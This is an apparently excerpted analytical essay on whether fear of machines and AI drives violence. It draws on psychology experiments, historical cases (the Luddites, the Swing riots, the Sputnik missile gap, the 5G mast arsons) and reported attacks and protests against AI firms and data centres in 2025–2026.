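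Psychologists disagree about whether fear of machines affects hostility between people. Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz reported 12 studies with more than 31,000 people in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (2020). Seven used existing surveys from the United States and Europe, dating from 1986 to 2017. In these surveys, people who worried more about automation tended to view immigrants more negatively. One explanation, from realistic group conflict theory, is that when machines leave fewer jobs, each remaining competitor seems a greater threat. However, people who are anxious about social change in general might dislike both robots and immigration without either feeling causing the other.

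Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray reported six studies with 3,312 participants in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020). Drawing attention to robot workers reduced prejudice and made people more willing to accept members of other groups as leaders or relatives. In a simulated economy, it also led people to pay members of different groups more equally. They argue that thinking about robots makes the differences between humans seem smaller and leads people to see humanity as one group.

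Two experiments in *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025) adapted the news page that Jackson and colleagues had used to make robots seem threatening. In one, with 400 participants, a greater robot threat made people less inclined to help members of another group but did not affect their inclination to help their own. This is nearly the opposite of what would be expected if the threat had strengthened a common human identity. In the other, with 270 participants, the threat reduced helpfulness among people who compared themselves with someone morally worse, but not among those who compared themselves with someone morally better.

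Xu and colleagues also made people feel threatened by showing them a video or giving them a writing task, with similar results. Three of their studies indicate that the threat works through collective anxiety, a worry about what will happen to people in general. In the study closest to real behaviour, 161 people could write letters of encouragement to someone in need, and those who felt more threatened by robots gave less of this help.

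Their largest study had 27,901 European respondents, but it is less convincing than that number suggests. It found that people who felt more threatened by robots tended to live in less generous countries, with a correlation of −0.125. The study used a single generosity score for each country, such as 53 for Ireland and 16 for Lithuania, so it did not show whether the people who felt threatened gave less themselves. Richer countries scored much higher on generosity (a correlation of 0.81 with the logarithm of national income per person), and their citizens felt slightly less threatened by robots. Judging from the reported correlations, controlling for national income alone would shrink the −0.125 to about −0.05. The experiments deserve more weight because they assigned people to conditions at random.

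All three sets of findings could be right. Someone can become less prejudiced against foreigners and also less willing to help them. How people think about robots may matter too. A worker who sees robots as outsiders may feel closer to other humans, while one who is thinking about how few jobs are left may see them as rivals. If so, fear of AI would be most likely to turn people against each other where jobs were disappearing and newcomers were looking for work. An experiment could test this by varying how threatening robots seem and how scarce jobs are.

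None of these studies shows that fear of machines leads to violence against other people. Withholding help is very different from attacking someone, and opposition to immigration is a political view that people can act on lawfully.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The finding that beliefs about the number of foreigners matter more than the real number may apply to some fears of AI better than to others. People have little way of knowing the share of immigrants in their district, but they know a lot about their own work. In Germany, the real share of foreigners did not predict perceived threat, but among the Claude users Anthropic interviewed, those in occupations more exposed to AI worried more about their jobs. People have no such experience of more distant dangers, such as AI helping terrorists or escaping human control, so these fears probably depend more on news and on what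 others say.

Contact with AI may also work differently from contact between people. Residents who get to know immigrants may find that the immigrants want the same things as everybody else. Someone who gets to know an AI system may find it friendly, but learns little about the plans of the company that owns it. More contact could even make workers more afraid if they see how much of their job the system can do.

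The games apply only partly to conflict over AI. They show that people will pay to disarm someone who could hurt them, and that they attack more often when they expect to lose more power. But in each game, one player's decision can determine the outcome, which is not true of one person's attack on the AI industry. Governments considering sabotage are more like the players, but they would not know the odds, which *Preventive Wars* gave its participants.

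## Machine breaking, Sputnik and burned phone masts as historical cases

Historical cases show how people act when the stakes are real, although nobody can assign countries to fear or calm at random. Farm workers who burned down farmhouses in England in 1830 risked hanging, while players in a laboratory game risk only a few dollars by attacking. The three cases below differ in how closely fear matched the technology. English workers feared machines that did take their work, and Americans in the late 1950s feared a Soviet missile force that was far smaller than they thought. In 2020, some Britons feared phone masts for a power the masts did not have.

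### The Luddites

The Luddites were textile workers who broke machines in the English Midlands and North between 1811 and 1816, in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. In Nottinghamshire they smashed stocking frames, a type of knitting machine that had been invented more than 200 years earlier and that the knitters used themselves. They objected to employers who made shoddy stockings on the frames, hired untrained workers and cut pay, and they often spared the frames of employers who paid the customary rates. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this kind of machine breaking "collective bargaining by riot".

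In Yorkshire, the croppers objected to the machine itself. They were skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth, and shearing frames did the same work. They had asked Parliament to enforce old laws against such machinery, but Parliament repealed those laws in 1809. Trade unions were illegal, food was expensive, and war with France had damaged trade.

New capability can help explain the attacks in Yorkshire but hardly those in Nottinghamshire, where the machines had barely changed. In both places workers had few lawful ways to get what they wanted, which fits the grievance explanation. The violence spread from machines to people. In April 1812 armed defenders drove Luddites away from a Yorkshire mill, mortally wounding two of them, and later that month Luddites shot and killed another mill owner, William Horsfall. This sequence resembles the experiments in which failed retaliation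 left people angrier, though one murder can't confirm the pattern.

### Captain Swing and the threshing machine

Threshing separates grain from its husks. English farm workers did it by hand in winter, when there was little other work, and it provided up to half of their winter income. Caprettini and Voth (2020) report in *Rage against the Machines* that a horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. Labourers could see from what the machines already did that this income was at risk.

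Riots began in Kent in August 1830, and by 1832 there had been about 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. According to Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019), they also burned farmhouses, sent landlords threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing", and drove out overseers of the poor, the officials who ran local poor relief. The army eventually stopped the riots. A special commission passed 252 death sentences, and the authorities carried out 19.

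Caprettini and Voth tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest by searching for records of them in 9,674 parishes, using agricultural surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one. Each additional machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots after adjustment for population density and other local differences.

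This comparison could understate or overstate the effect of machines on unrest. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect, or some other local condition may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type, which influenced where farmers used machines but should have had no other connection with unrest. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay.

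Parishes with only heavy soil had on average 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than parishes with none. If soil affected riots only through machines, this implies about 6.4 riots per machine (0.218 ÷ 0.034). Economists call this method **instrumental variables**. Heavy soil had no clear relationship with spending on poor relief, population density or unrest before 1830, which supports this assumption, but so little unrest was recorded before 1830 that a small difference would have been hard to detect.

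The figure of 6.4 is too high to be the average effect of a machine. The parishes had about 600 recorded machines, which at 6.4 riots each would have caused about 3,800 riots, more than actually took place. Chance may explain part of the excess, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 9.5. The simple comparison would attribute only 7% or 8% of the riots to recorded machines, which is probably too low because most machines left no record. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertised one. The study is good evidence that the machines caused unrest, but not of how much unrest they caused.

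The relationship between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearer to manufacturing towns, where a labourer who lost his winter work had a better chance of finding another job. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which poor families had once kept a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive because the soil method did not work well in the smaller groups, so they relied on the simple comparison.

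They had too little data to test another common explanation, discontent with poor relief. The attacks on overseers suggest it mattered, and many rioters demanded higher wages as well as the removal of machines. A bad harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium added to the unrest. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compares the riots to a wildfire and says they were never only about resistance to technology.

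Farm labourers also had no vote, which may help to explain why so many people in so many counties turned to arson. It can't explain why one parish rioted and its neighbour didn't, because labourers in both lacked the vote. The riots probably helped to bring about the Reform Act of 1832, which gave the vote to many middle-class men, but most farm labourers didn't get it until 1884.

### Was there a panic over Sputnik?

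The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. According to PBS's *Sputnik's Impact on America*, it was about the size of a beach ball, weighed 184 pounds and carried a simple transmitter that beeped. The satellite was harmless, but a rocket powerful enough to put it into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

Wilkinson's *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space* shows that newspapers made this connection within two days. The inference was reasonable but not entirely new, because Moscow had announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August. Sputnik made that announcement harder to dismiss. It also helped President Eisenhower's critics make their case against him. Eisenhower said that the satellite did not worry him "one iota".

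The public reaction to Sputnik seems to have been calmer than the national panic that popular histories often describe. In International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), the record of a seminar held a year later, the social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed the polls and concluded that if there had been any trauma, it was in Washington and not among the public. In one national survey, 13% thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level. Sixty percent of a Gallup sample in Washington and Chicago expected the next great advance to be American.

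Many people knew little about satellites. In Baltimore, only about 17% had a realistic idea of what one was, and that figure hardly changed after weeks of heavy news coverage. Several of these samples were local, so they may not represent the country.

American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik* (2017) cites polls that sound much more alarming. Gallup found that half of Americans thought the Soviets led in missiles and long-distance rockets. By early 1958, more than a third thought Soviet missiles could destroy most US cities within hours, and one in three expected a third world war by the early 1960s. Americans had already worried about nuclear war for years, so without earlier answers to the same questions, we can't tell how much of this fear came from Sputnik.

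The two sets of polls are more compatible than they look. The 13% and the 36% in Michael's survey add up to 49%, almost the same as the half who told Gallup that the Soviets were ahead. Many people seem to have believed in a Soviet lead without believing that it would last. Asking them only who was ahead would make them look more frightened than they were.

Michael also argued that politicians and journalists overestimated how alarmed the public was. Officials judged public feeling by the amount of news coverage, and their own statements then produced more coverage. The risk amplification framework describes this kind of loop, which doesn't require most of the public to be afraid. The loop may also have extended to Moscow. According to Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race*, Soviet leaders saw the satellite as little more than a source of bragging rights until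 the outcry in the American press persuaded them to do more.

### The missile gap

Sputnik strengthened the belief in a "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), an internal history by two CIA analysts, compares the forecasts US intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had.

| Date | Actual launchers | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
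|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was therefore 35 to 50 times too high, even though professional analysts with access to secret information had made it. They mainly misjudged what the Soviets would choose to do with their capability. They were right that the Soviets had a working missile and were still testing it, but they did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of these cumbersome rockets and wait for a better model.

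Satellite and spy-plane photographs corrected most of the error. They showed that many suspected missile sites were empty, and in September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. The new estimate, printed in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), also forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, a range that included the true figure of 91. The head of Air Force intelligence disagreed and still believed the mid-1961 figure was about 50.

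People on both sides had reasons to encourage the higher numbers. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that the Air Force gained from a larger Soviet threat and that Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, could use it against the Republican administration. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated too. He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. Eisenhower had photographs that cast doubt on the gap, but he could not publish them without revealing American spy flights over the Soviet Union. The United States never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union during these years.

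The fear had lasting effects. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the apparent Soviet success of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and to spend more on science education. President Kennedy continued the expansion. By September 1967, according to a speech by Defence Secretary Robert McNamara, the country had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers on land and 656 Polaris launchers on submarines.

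Belief in the missile gap can't explain all of these weapons, because the government had known since 1961 that the gap did not exist. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) argued that planners must assume "a worst plausible case" about an enemy's capabilities and intentions. Under such a rule, frightening estimates increase spending more easily than reassuring ones reduce it. Even so, the United States responded by building weapons rather than launching a preventive attack.

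### Burned phone masts

In early 2020 a conspiracy theory spread that 5G, a new generation of mobile phone networks, was causing COVID-19. Radio signals can't create or carry a virus, and the British communications regulator, Ofcom (2020), said 5G and COVID-19 were unrelated.

*How a 5G Coronavirus Conspiracy Theory Fueled Arson and Harassment in Britain* (Satariano and Alba, 2020) reported on 10 April that there had been more than 30 acts of arson and vandalism that month and roughly 80 cases of people harassing telecoms technicians. By early May, there had been 77 arson attacks and 180 reports of abuse since 30 March, according to a Wired article excerpted in Slashdot's *Dozens More Arson Attacks on UK Phone Masts Over 5G Conspiracy Theory*. Near the end of May, The Herald put the number of arson attacks at 87. The fires had therefore become much less frequent, even though the pandemic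 continued and companies were still building 5G networks.

Most of the attackers seem to have mistaken other masts for 5G ones. Vodafone said that only five of its 24 damaged masts carried 5G, according to Trusted Reviews' *Coronavirus conspiracy theorists have attacked over 50 phone masts*, and the operator EE said that very few of its own did. One of the masts served a hospital in Birmingham, according to BBC's *Coronavirus*. The BBC notes that attacks on 5G masts had begun before the pandemic, so the virus theory probably added to an existing hostility.

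For *Pylons ablaze* (2020), the psychologists Daniel Jolley and Jenny Paterson surveyed 601 British adults on 10 April, while the attacks were happening. Participants rated their belief in the theory and their current anger. They then read a short news report of mast fires and rated how justified the fires were and how likely they themselves were to do something similar. All the scales ran from 1 to 7.

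Most people rejected both the theory and the violence. Average scores were 1.93 for belief, 1.72 for justification of the fires, and 1.23 for willingness to take part. But people who believed the theory more strongly tended to see the fires as more justified (a correlation of 0.53) and to be more willing to take part (0.31).

Belief in the 5G theory had almost no correlation with justifying violence in general (0.03) or with being willing to use it (−0.04). This supports the perception explanation, since believers' approval of burning masts seems to have been tied to this particular belief. But the survey can't show that the belief came first. Someone who already hated phone masts could have welcomed a theory that made burning them look like self-defence.

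Anger accounted for very little of the link between belief and violence in Jolley and Paterson's data, although they conclude that it explains the link. A one-point increase in belief went with an increase of 0.44 in how justified people thought the fires were, and anger accounted for only 0.01 of that. It accounted for more among more paranoid participants, but the amount was still tiny. Participants reported how angry they felt at that moment, not how angry they were with phone companies, so the study may not have measured the relevant anger. Alternatively, believers may have approved of the fires because they thought the fires would save lives, whether or not they felt angry.

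Even among believers, arson must have been extremely rare. If only 1% of Britain's roughly 53 million adults firmly believed the theory, and a different believer started each of the 87 fires, about one believer in 6,000 would have been an arsonist. The survey can help explain why some people sympathised with the attacks, but not how the arsonists differed from other believers.

### Comparing the cases

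| | Machine breaking | Sputnik and the missile gap | Phone masts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the technology could do | Replace hand labour, or let employers cut pay | Orbit a transmitter; the same rocket could carry a warhead | Carry phone calls and data |
| What people believed | They would lose work or wages | The Soviets had a large and growing missile lead | 5G caused COVID-19 |
| Who acted | Textile and farm workers | The US government | A small number of individuals |
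| Against whom or what | Machines, employers and officials | The Soviet Union, through an arms build-up | Masts and technicians |
| What else was going on | Costly food, low wages, no vote | Cold War, party politics, secrecy | A pandemic and a lockdown |

The mast fires show that people may attack a technology that has none of the harmful capability they fear. The threshing machines show that real capability can also cause violence, though its effect depends on what else people have to live on. These cases can't show whether perceived or actual capability is usually the more important cause.

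The cases also suggest that people are more likely to attack a technology they can physically reach. A few workers could destroy a threshing machine in minutes, and one person could burn a phone mast. Frightened Americans could not reach a Soviet rocket, so the response to Sputnik came from their government. Physical access may also affect which AI targets people attack. But with so few cases, many other differences could explain the pattern. For example, the missile gap concerned a foreign enemy, which citizens usually expect their government to deal with.

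A more serious problem is that these cases are famous because people reacted strongly. Suppose that 100 technologies had each frightened the public, that five had led to violence, and that people had serious economic grievances in all five cases. From those five alone, grievances would look like the cause. But if people had similar grievances in 90 of the 95 peaceful cases, the rate of violence among all cases with grievances would be 5 in 95, barely higher than the overall rate of 5 in 100. Caprettini and Voth avoid this problem within England by including the 86% of parishes that had no Swing riots. Nobody has a similar list of all the technologies people have feared.

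### A feared technology that met little violence

By contrast, the United States had no machine-breaking movement like the Captain Swing riots when automation spread after the Second World War. In 1962 President Kennedy said the major domestic challenge of the decade was to maintain full employment while automation replaced workers, and machines did go on to replace many telephone operators and bookkeepers.

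Caprettini and Voth suggest why such changes have caused less unrest than threshing machines did. Telephone operators and secretaries were a small part of the workforce, and their jobs disappeared fairly gradually. Recent technologies have also often created skilled jobs. The threshing machine, which farmers ran with horses, women and boys, quickly removed the main winter income of the largest group of workers in most English counties. If this explanation is right, the speed and concentration of job losses may matter more than how impressive a machine is, but Caprettini and Voth do not test it.

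Bargaining power may also have helped keep the peace. In 1960 the dockers' union on the US West Coast agreed to let employers bring in new machinery in return for employer-funded guaranteed earnings and early retirement. The Luddites could not legally form a union to make such a deal. But the US also had a long economic boom in the 1960s, so plentiful jobs may have mattered as much as the right to negotiate.

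## Attacks and threats linked to AI in 2025 and 2026

In the United States, two attacks in April 2026 drew most of the attention, but injured no one. In Europe, anarchist cells sabotaged building sites and power lines. Officials dealing with data centres reported threats, and a few protests ended in vandalism or mass arrests. Nothing in the reaction to AI so far resembles the Swing riots, and most people who object to AI or data centres have not attacked, threatened or vandalised anything.

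### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, a firebomb set fire to a gate at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Later that morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at the company's headquarters. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges that Moreno-Gama threw the firebomb and then told security staff at the headquarters he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. The complaint does not name Altman or OpenAI, but both confirmed to the press that they were the targets, according to Fortune (2026).

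The US Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) lists two federal charges, the more serious of which carries five to 20 years in prison. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) announces further state charges. The defendant, Moreno-Gama, pleaded not guilty to attempted murder.

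Police say he was carrying a document in three parts. In the first, the writer listed names and addresses of executives and investors and said that someone who urges others to kill must lead by example. The second discussed "our impending extinction" and the risk AI poses to humanity. The third was a letter telling Altman to redeem himself if he survived. As Villalobos describes it, the document contained no complaint about jobs, electricity or anything ChatGPT does today. If he wrote it, his motive was a prediction that AI would cause human extinction.

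The document also suggests why someone might attack the AI industry even though one person can barely slow it. Its writer hoped others would follow, and the letter to Altman hints that the writer also wanted to punish him.

The defence gave a different explanation in July, when his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). Both accounts could be true, because illness might explain why he acted when other people with the same fears did not, and the fears might explain whom he chose. Police have also considered whether he had help. They were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, though that is weak evidence of a conspiracy (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

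The shooting reported in Altman's neighbourhood two days after the firebombing should not be counted as an attack over AI, because OpenAI told Fox News that the incident had no connection with him. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) describes "possible shots fired" and the detention of two people, whom police booked for negligently discharging a firearm. The Next Web (2026) called it the second security incident at Altman's property in three days.

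### Data centres and local officials

An attacker shot at Ron Gibson's house in Indianapolis four days before the firebombing and left a note against data centres. Gibson's eight-year-old son was at home with him, according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*. A city commission had approved the data centre on 1 April, five days before the shooting (ABC News, 2026). Police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident" and had arrested nobody by 7 April (The Washington Times, 2026).

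The note shows what its writer opposed but not why. The complaint could have been about electricity bills, water or the AI models the site would run. The best guess is that the writer objected to the local effects, because the attacker targeted a councillor who had backed one building in one neighbourhood, not someone who develops AI.

Threats seem to follow a similar pattern. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) found that some of the most threatening language appears when local authorities are deciding on new data centres. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, September 2026) described threats to officials and arrests of residents at public meetings. A resident arrested for defying the chair of a meeting hasn't necessarily threatened anyone, so counting such arrests together with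 threats would exaggerate the danger.

Some cases are only loosely connected to AI. In June the FBI said it had disrupted a plot to attack a martial arts event in front of the White House. According to Abrams, an affidavit alleges that one suspect had been in contact with a religious, anti-government group whose concerns included data centres using up local water. This is weak evidence that data centres motivated the plot.

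The largest confrontation was in Amsterdam, where police arrested 150 to 200 people at a Microsoft data centre site. Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*, from November 2026, reports that police had first seized break-in tools and let the protesters continue. Police said some of the group then entered the construction site "with violence", and also reported damage and suspected theft. The protest was against using fossil fuel generators to power data centres, and the coalition behind it wanted a halt to data centre expansion. The arrests were for suspected trespassing, which can be peaceful, so their number doesn't show how many people were violent.

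Lawful opposition is much larger. Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren't Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026) says that 1,416 data centres were built or approved across 45 US states in 2025, triggering a wave of objections over the environment, quality of life and corporate power. Abrams reports that 14 states were considering moratoriums. The number of organised opposition groups reportedly grew from 396 to 833 in early 2026, but this is hard to interpret without knowing who counted them and how, since a neighbourhood web page and a statewide campaign might each count as one group.

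Even if the number of groups did double, violence would not necessarily have risen too, because groups give angry residents a lawful way to act.

### Sabotage and vandalism

European anarchists were attacking technology long before ChatGPT was released. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes the Vulkangruppe, a German network that has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011 on targets including railways and power lines. In January 2026, the Vulkangruppe claimed responsibility for an attack on power cables in Berlin that cut off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. It said it was acting against the fossil fuel industry and the energy consumption of AI data centres.

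Two months earlier, an anarchist cell had set fire to the construction site of an AI campus at a data centre in Meudon, France. The cell accused the owner, Equinix, of complicity in mass surveillance and the war in Gaza. In April 2026, anarchists claimed responsibility for attacks on a university technology centre under construction in Pisa and on electrical installations near Bourges that supply arms factories. They objected to links between technology, research and war.

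Also in April, Italian authorities arrested a 26-year-old in Rome for allegedly preparing attacks inspired by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people in the United States between 1978 and 1996. According to Lubrano, the suspect wanted to destroy modern technological society. He ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers, though following the account does not imply support for his alleged plans.

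Public statements by such groups are evidence of motive, but they are also propaganda. A network that has attacked power lines for years may mention AI because AI is in the news. Attacks on Tesla dealerships in several European cities in spring 2025 are even harder to interpret. Anarchists had called for them, calling the company a symbol of surveillance and environmental harm, but many people were also protesting against its chief executive, Elon Musk, for his role in the US government.

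In September 2026 vandals damaged the Montreal offices of Mila, Quebec's AI institute, and of an unnamed AI company nearby. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab, Leave Graffiti* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a police statement that about ten people smashed windows and left graffiti, which is less than "ransack" suggests. Police questioned one woman and released her without conditions. Wilkins connects the damage with anxiety about an AI doomsday, but one slogan, "burn the data centers", could equally reflect opposition to data centres.

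Driverless cars are one of the few AI systems that anyone can reach on the street. During protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, people burned several Waymo robotaxis. Because the protests were not about AI, the fires are poor evidence of hostility to it. Some of those responsible may have disliked the cars' cameras, and others may have burned the cars just because they were nearby.

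### Motives, and the explanations they fit

| Case | Motive in evidence | Explanation it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars, Los Angeles, June 2025 | Unknown | Unclear |
| Building site, Meudon, November 2025 | Distrust of the company; surveillance and war | Grievance |
| Power cables, Berlin, January 2026 | Energy use; general hostility to technology | Partly grievance |
| Alleged plot, Rome, April 2026 | General hostility to technology | None of the three |
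| Councillor's house, Indianapolis, April 2026 | Opposition to data centres, probably over local costs | Grievance |
| Altman's home and OpenAI, April 2026 | Belief that AI will cause extinction; psychosis, according to the defence | Perception |
| Mila, Montreal, September 2026 | Opposition to data centres; otherwise unknown | Unclear |
| Microsoft site, Amsterdam, November 2026 | Fossil fuel generators | Grievance |

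The grievance explanation fits more of these cases than the other two do. That may partly be because a data centre is easier to reach than a future AI model.

The capability explanation fits none of the cases directly, though progress in AI is one reason companies build data centres. The belief alleged in the Altman case was also about future capability. Real progress or other people's warnings could have contributed to that belief, and the court documents don't show which mattered more.

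None of these attacks was clearly about jobs, although job loss was the most common worry in YouGov's survey. In August 2025, *Anti-tech extremism* (Combs, 2025) reported Lubrano's warning that AI's effects, including job losses, might lead anarchists and eco-terrorists to step up their activity. Attacks followed, but for other stated reasons. Perhaps AI hasn't yet removed enough jobs in any one place to provoke attacks, the way threshing machines did in English villages.

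Displaced workers may also find it hard to decide whom to blame, because when an automated system harms someone, no particular person may seem to have made the decision. Abrams describes a framework by Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence, that calls this an "accountability gap". Lubrano adds that people may then turn their anger on visible individuals and buildings. This could explain why a chief executive or a councillor becomes a target, but neither the document in San Francisco nor the note in Indianapolis is known to describe such a harm.

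### Do attacks follow AI announcements or planning decisions?

The Indianapolis shooting came five days after a planning decision about the building that Gibson had backed. If a district had four such decisions a year, a random date would fall within five days after one of them only about 5% of the time. Together with the note, the timing makes a connection very likely. Several other attacks also targeted particular buildings, including the construction sites in Meudon, Pisa and Amsterdam.

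The attack on Altman's home is harder to connect with an event. Metavert dates an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the same month, and The Next Web notes that the attack coincided with a critical profile of Altman in *The New Yorker*. But Moreno-Gama had checked into a San Francisco hotel by 6 April, according to records Maxwell describes. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) recounts a podcast interview, months earlier, in which he had reportedly suggested killing chief executives.

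Even a closer match in timing between an attack and an AI release wouldn't prove much, because releases are frequent. If important announcements came at random, at an average of one every two weeks, about 39% of dates would fall within a week after one.

The hotel records also make it unlikely that the Indianapolis shooting inspired the journey, since Moreno-Gama checked in on the day it happened. Lubrano reports that he was instead inspired by Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in an attack unrelated to AI.

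Public worry can't explain the timing either. A week before the shooting, Quinnipiac University (2026) released a poll that found more concern than excitement about AI, including concern about data centres. But in Pew's surveys concern had been at about the same level since 2023, and no similar week had occurred in that time.

The timing therefore weakly suggests that the incidents are linked more closely to planning decisions than to AI announcements. The evidence is a few cases that made the news, and the link to a local planning decision is easy to find when an attacker leaves a note about a data centre. A proper test would compare complete lists of incidents, model releases and planning decisions, but no complete list of incidents exists.

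### How common the violence is

Lubrano writes that researchers have no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, and that in existing databases these attacks are often filed under other headings, such as environmentalism. The Counter Extremism Project notes that counterterrorism debates have concentrated on how extremists might use AI and neglected AI as a target. Some of the apparent rise in attacks since 2025 may come from people starting to look for them.

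Violence over AI is a small part of political violence in the United States. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) counted 74 attacks and disrupted plots of all kinds in 2025. Of the 2026 US cases described here, only the attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco were clearly linked to AI and involved either an attempt to hurt someone or a disregard for whether anyone was hurt.

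Two attacks are too few to establish the escalation that Abrams and Lubrano both see, though they may be right. If such attacks averaged one a year over the long run, the country would see two or more in about 26% of years by chance alone. The European figures Lubrano cites don't show a steady rise either. In Europol's data, left-wing and anarchist attacks made up 46% of terrorist attacks in 2023, 26% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. Those are shares of a changing total, and many of the attacks had nothing to do with technology.

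Polls on support for violence, like PRRI's, are about politics in general, not AI. In Verasight's *Views on political violence* (2026), a May survey of 504 US adults, 86% said assaulting someone for a cause they themselves agreed with was unacceptable, and about 7% said it was acceptable. In YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026), 5% said politicians were sometimes justified in calling for violence against their enemies.

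Even these low figures may be too high. If one in ten respondents clicked at random on a five-point scale, and two of the points meant "acceptable", those careless answers alone would account for four of Verasight's seven percentage points. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from Ohio State University's IDEA, describes a survey that used AI to ask people follow-up questions. The survey found far less support for violence than recent polls had, including one in which 24% agreed that violence is sometimes justified.

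Younger adults are less firmly opposed than older adults to hostile acts against political opponents or property. In late 2025, PRRI (2026) asked about five such acts, ranging from publishing private information to killing. Depending on the act, 41% to 62% of adults under 30 completely disagreed that it was justified, compared with 58% to 84% of those aged 65 and over. Some of the remaining respondents may have mostly disagreed. Concern about AI has also risen among young adults, but that finding comes from a separate survey, so the results don't show that the young people who worry about AI are the ones who tolerate violence.

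### Whether talk about AI contributes to violence

Researchers disagree about which kind of talk about AI is more dangerous. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, Combs (2026) reports the view that describing AI as both inevitable and disruptive can create desperation. On this view, enthusiastic companies share some responsibility, because people who think nothing can stop AI may give up on lawful protest.

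Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, is more worried about warnings of catastrophe. She argues that people who believe the end is near tolerate more risk and feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply, and she compares this with the apocalyptic beliefs of Islamic State and of white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse. Her main example is Moreno-Gama, who said on the podcast that AI would probably end the human race. She also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. But the leader's belief doesn't show that any of the deaths resulted from an attempt to stop AI.

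Apocalyptic belief is also too common to explain much by itself. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times, and almost none of them attack anyone. The belief might still matter when combined with something rarer, such as mental illness or a conviction that nothing lawful will work.

The two views are more compatible than they seem. A warning of extinction raises the stakes, and talk of inevitability makes lawful remedies seem useless. If losing faith in ordinary protest makes violence more acceptable, as Tausch's surveys suggest, a message that combined the two would be the most worrying. A warning that offered a practical step, such as supporting a law, might make violence less likely. An experiment could test this by giving people the same warning with and without a lawful remedy, then asking about violence. Hoes and Gilardi's headline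 experiments come closest, but they measured beliefs about risk rather than attitudes to violence.

Asking people to stop giving warnings also has a drawback, because the public needs to hear about a danger if it is real. Abrams agrees that AI companies must be open about risks. She objects to exaggeration, and to companies that warn of disaster while competing to build the technology faster. Companies would find it hard to address the second objection just by softening their language.

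AI executives have warned the public about AI's risks and also called for calm. Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and after the attack he published a blog post asking for less heated rhetoric against AI. Anthropic has called for slower AI development worldwide, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a sober, fact-based discussion of the risks. These positions are consistent if the risks are serious, but people who already distrust the companies may see a request for calm as an attempt to silence critics.

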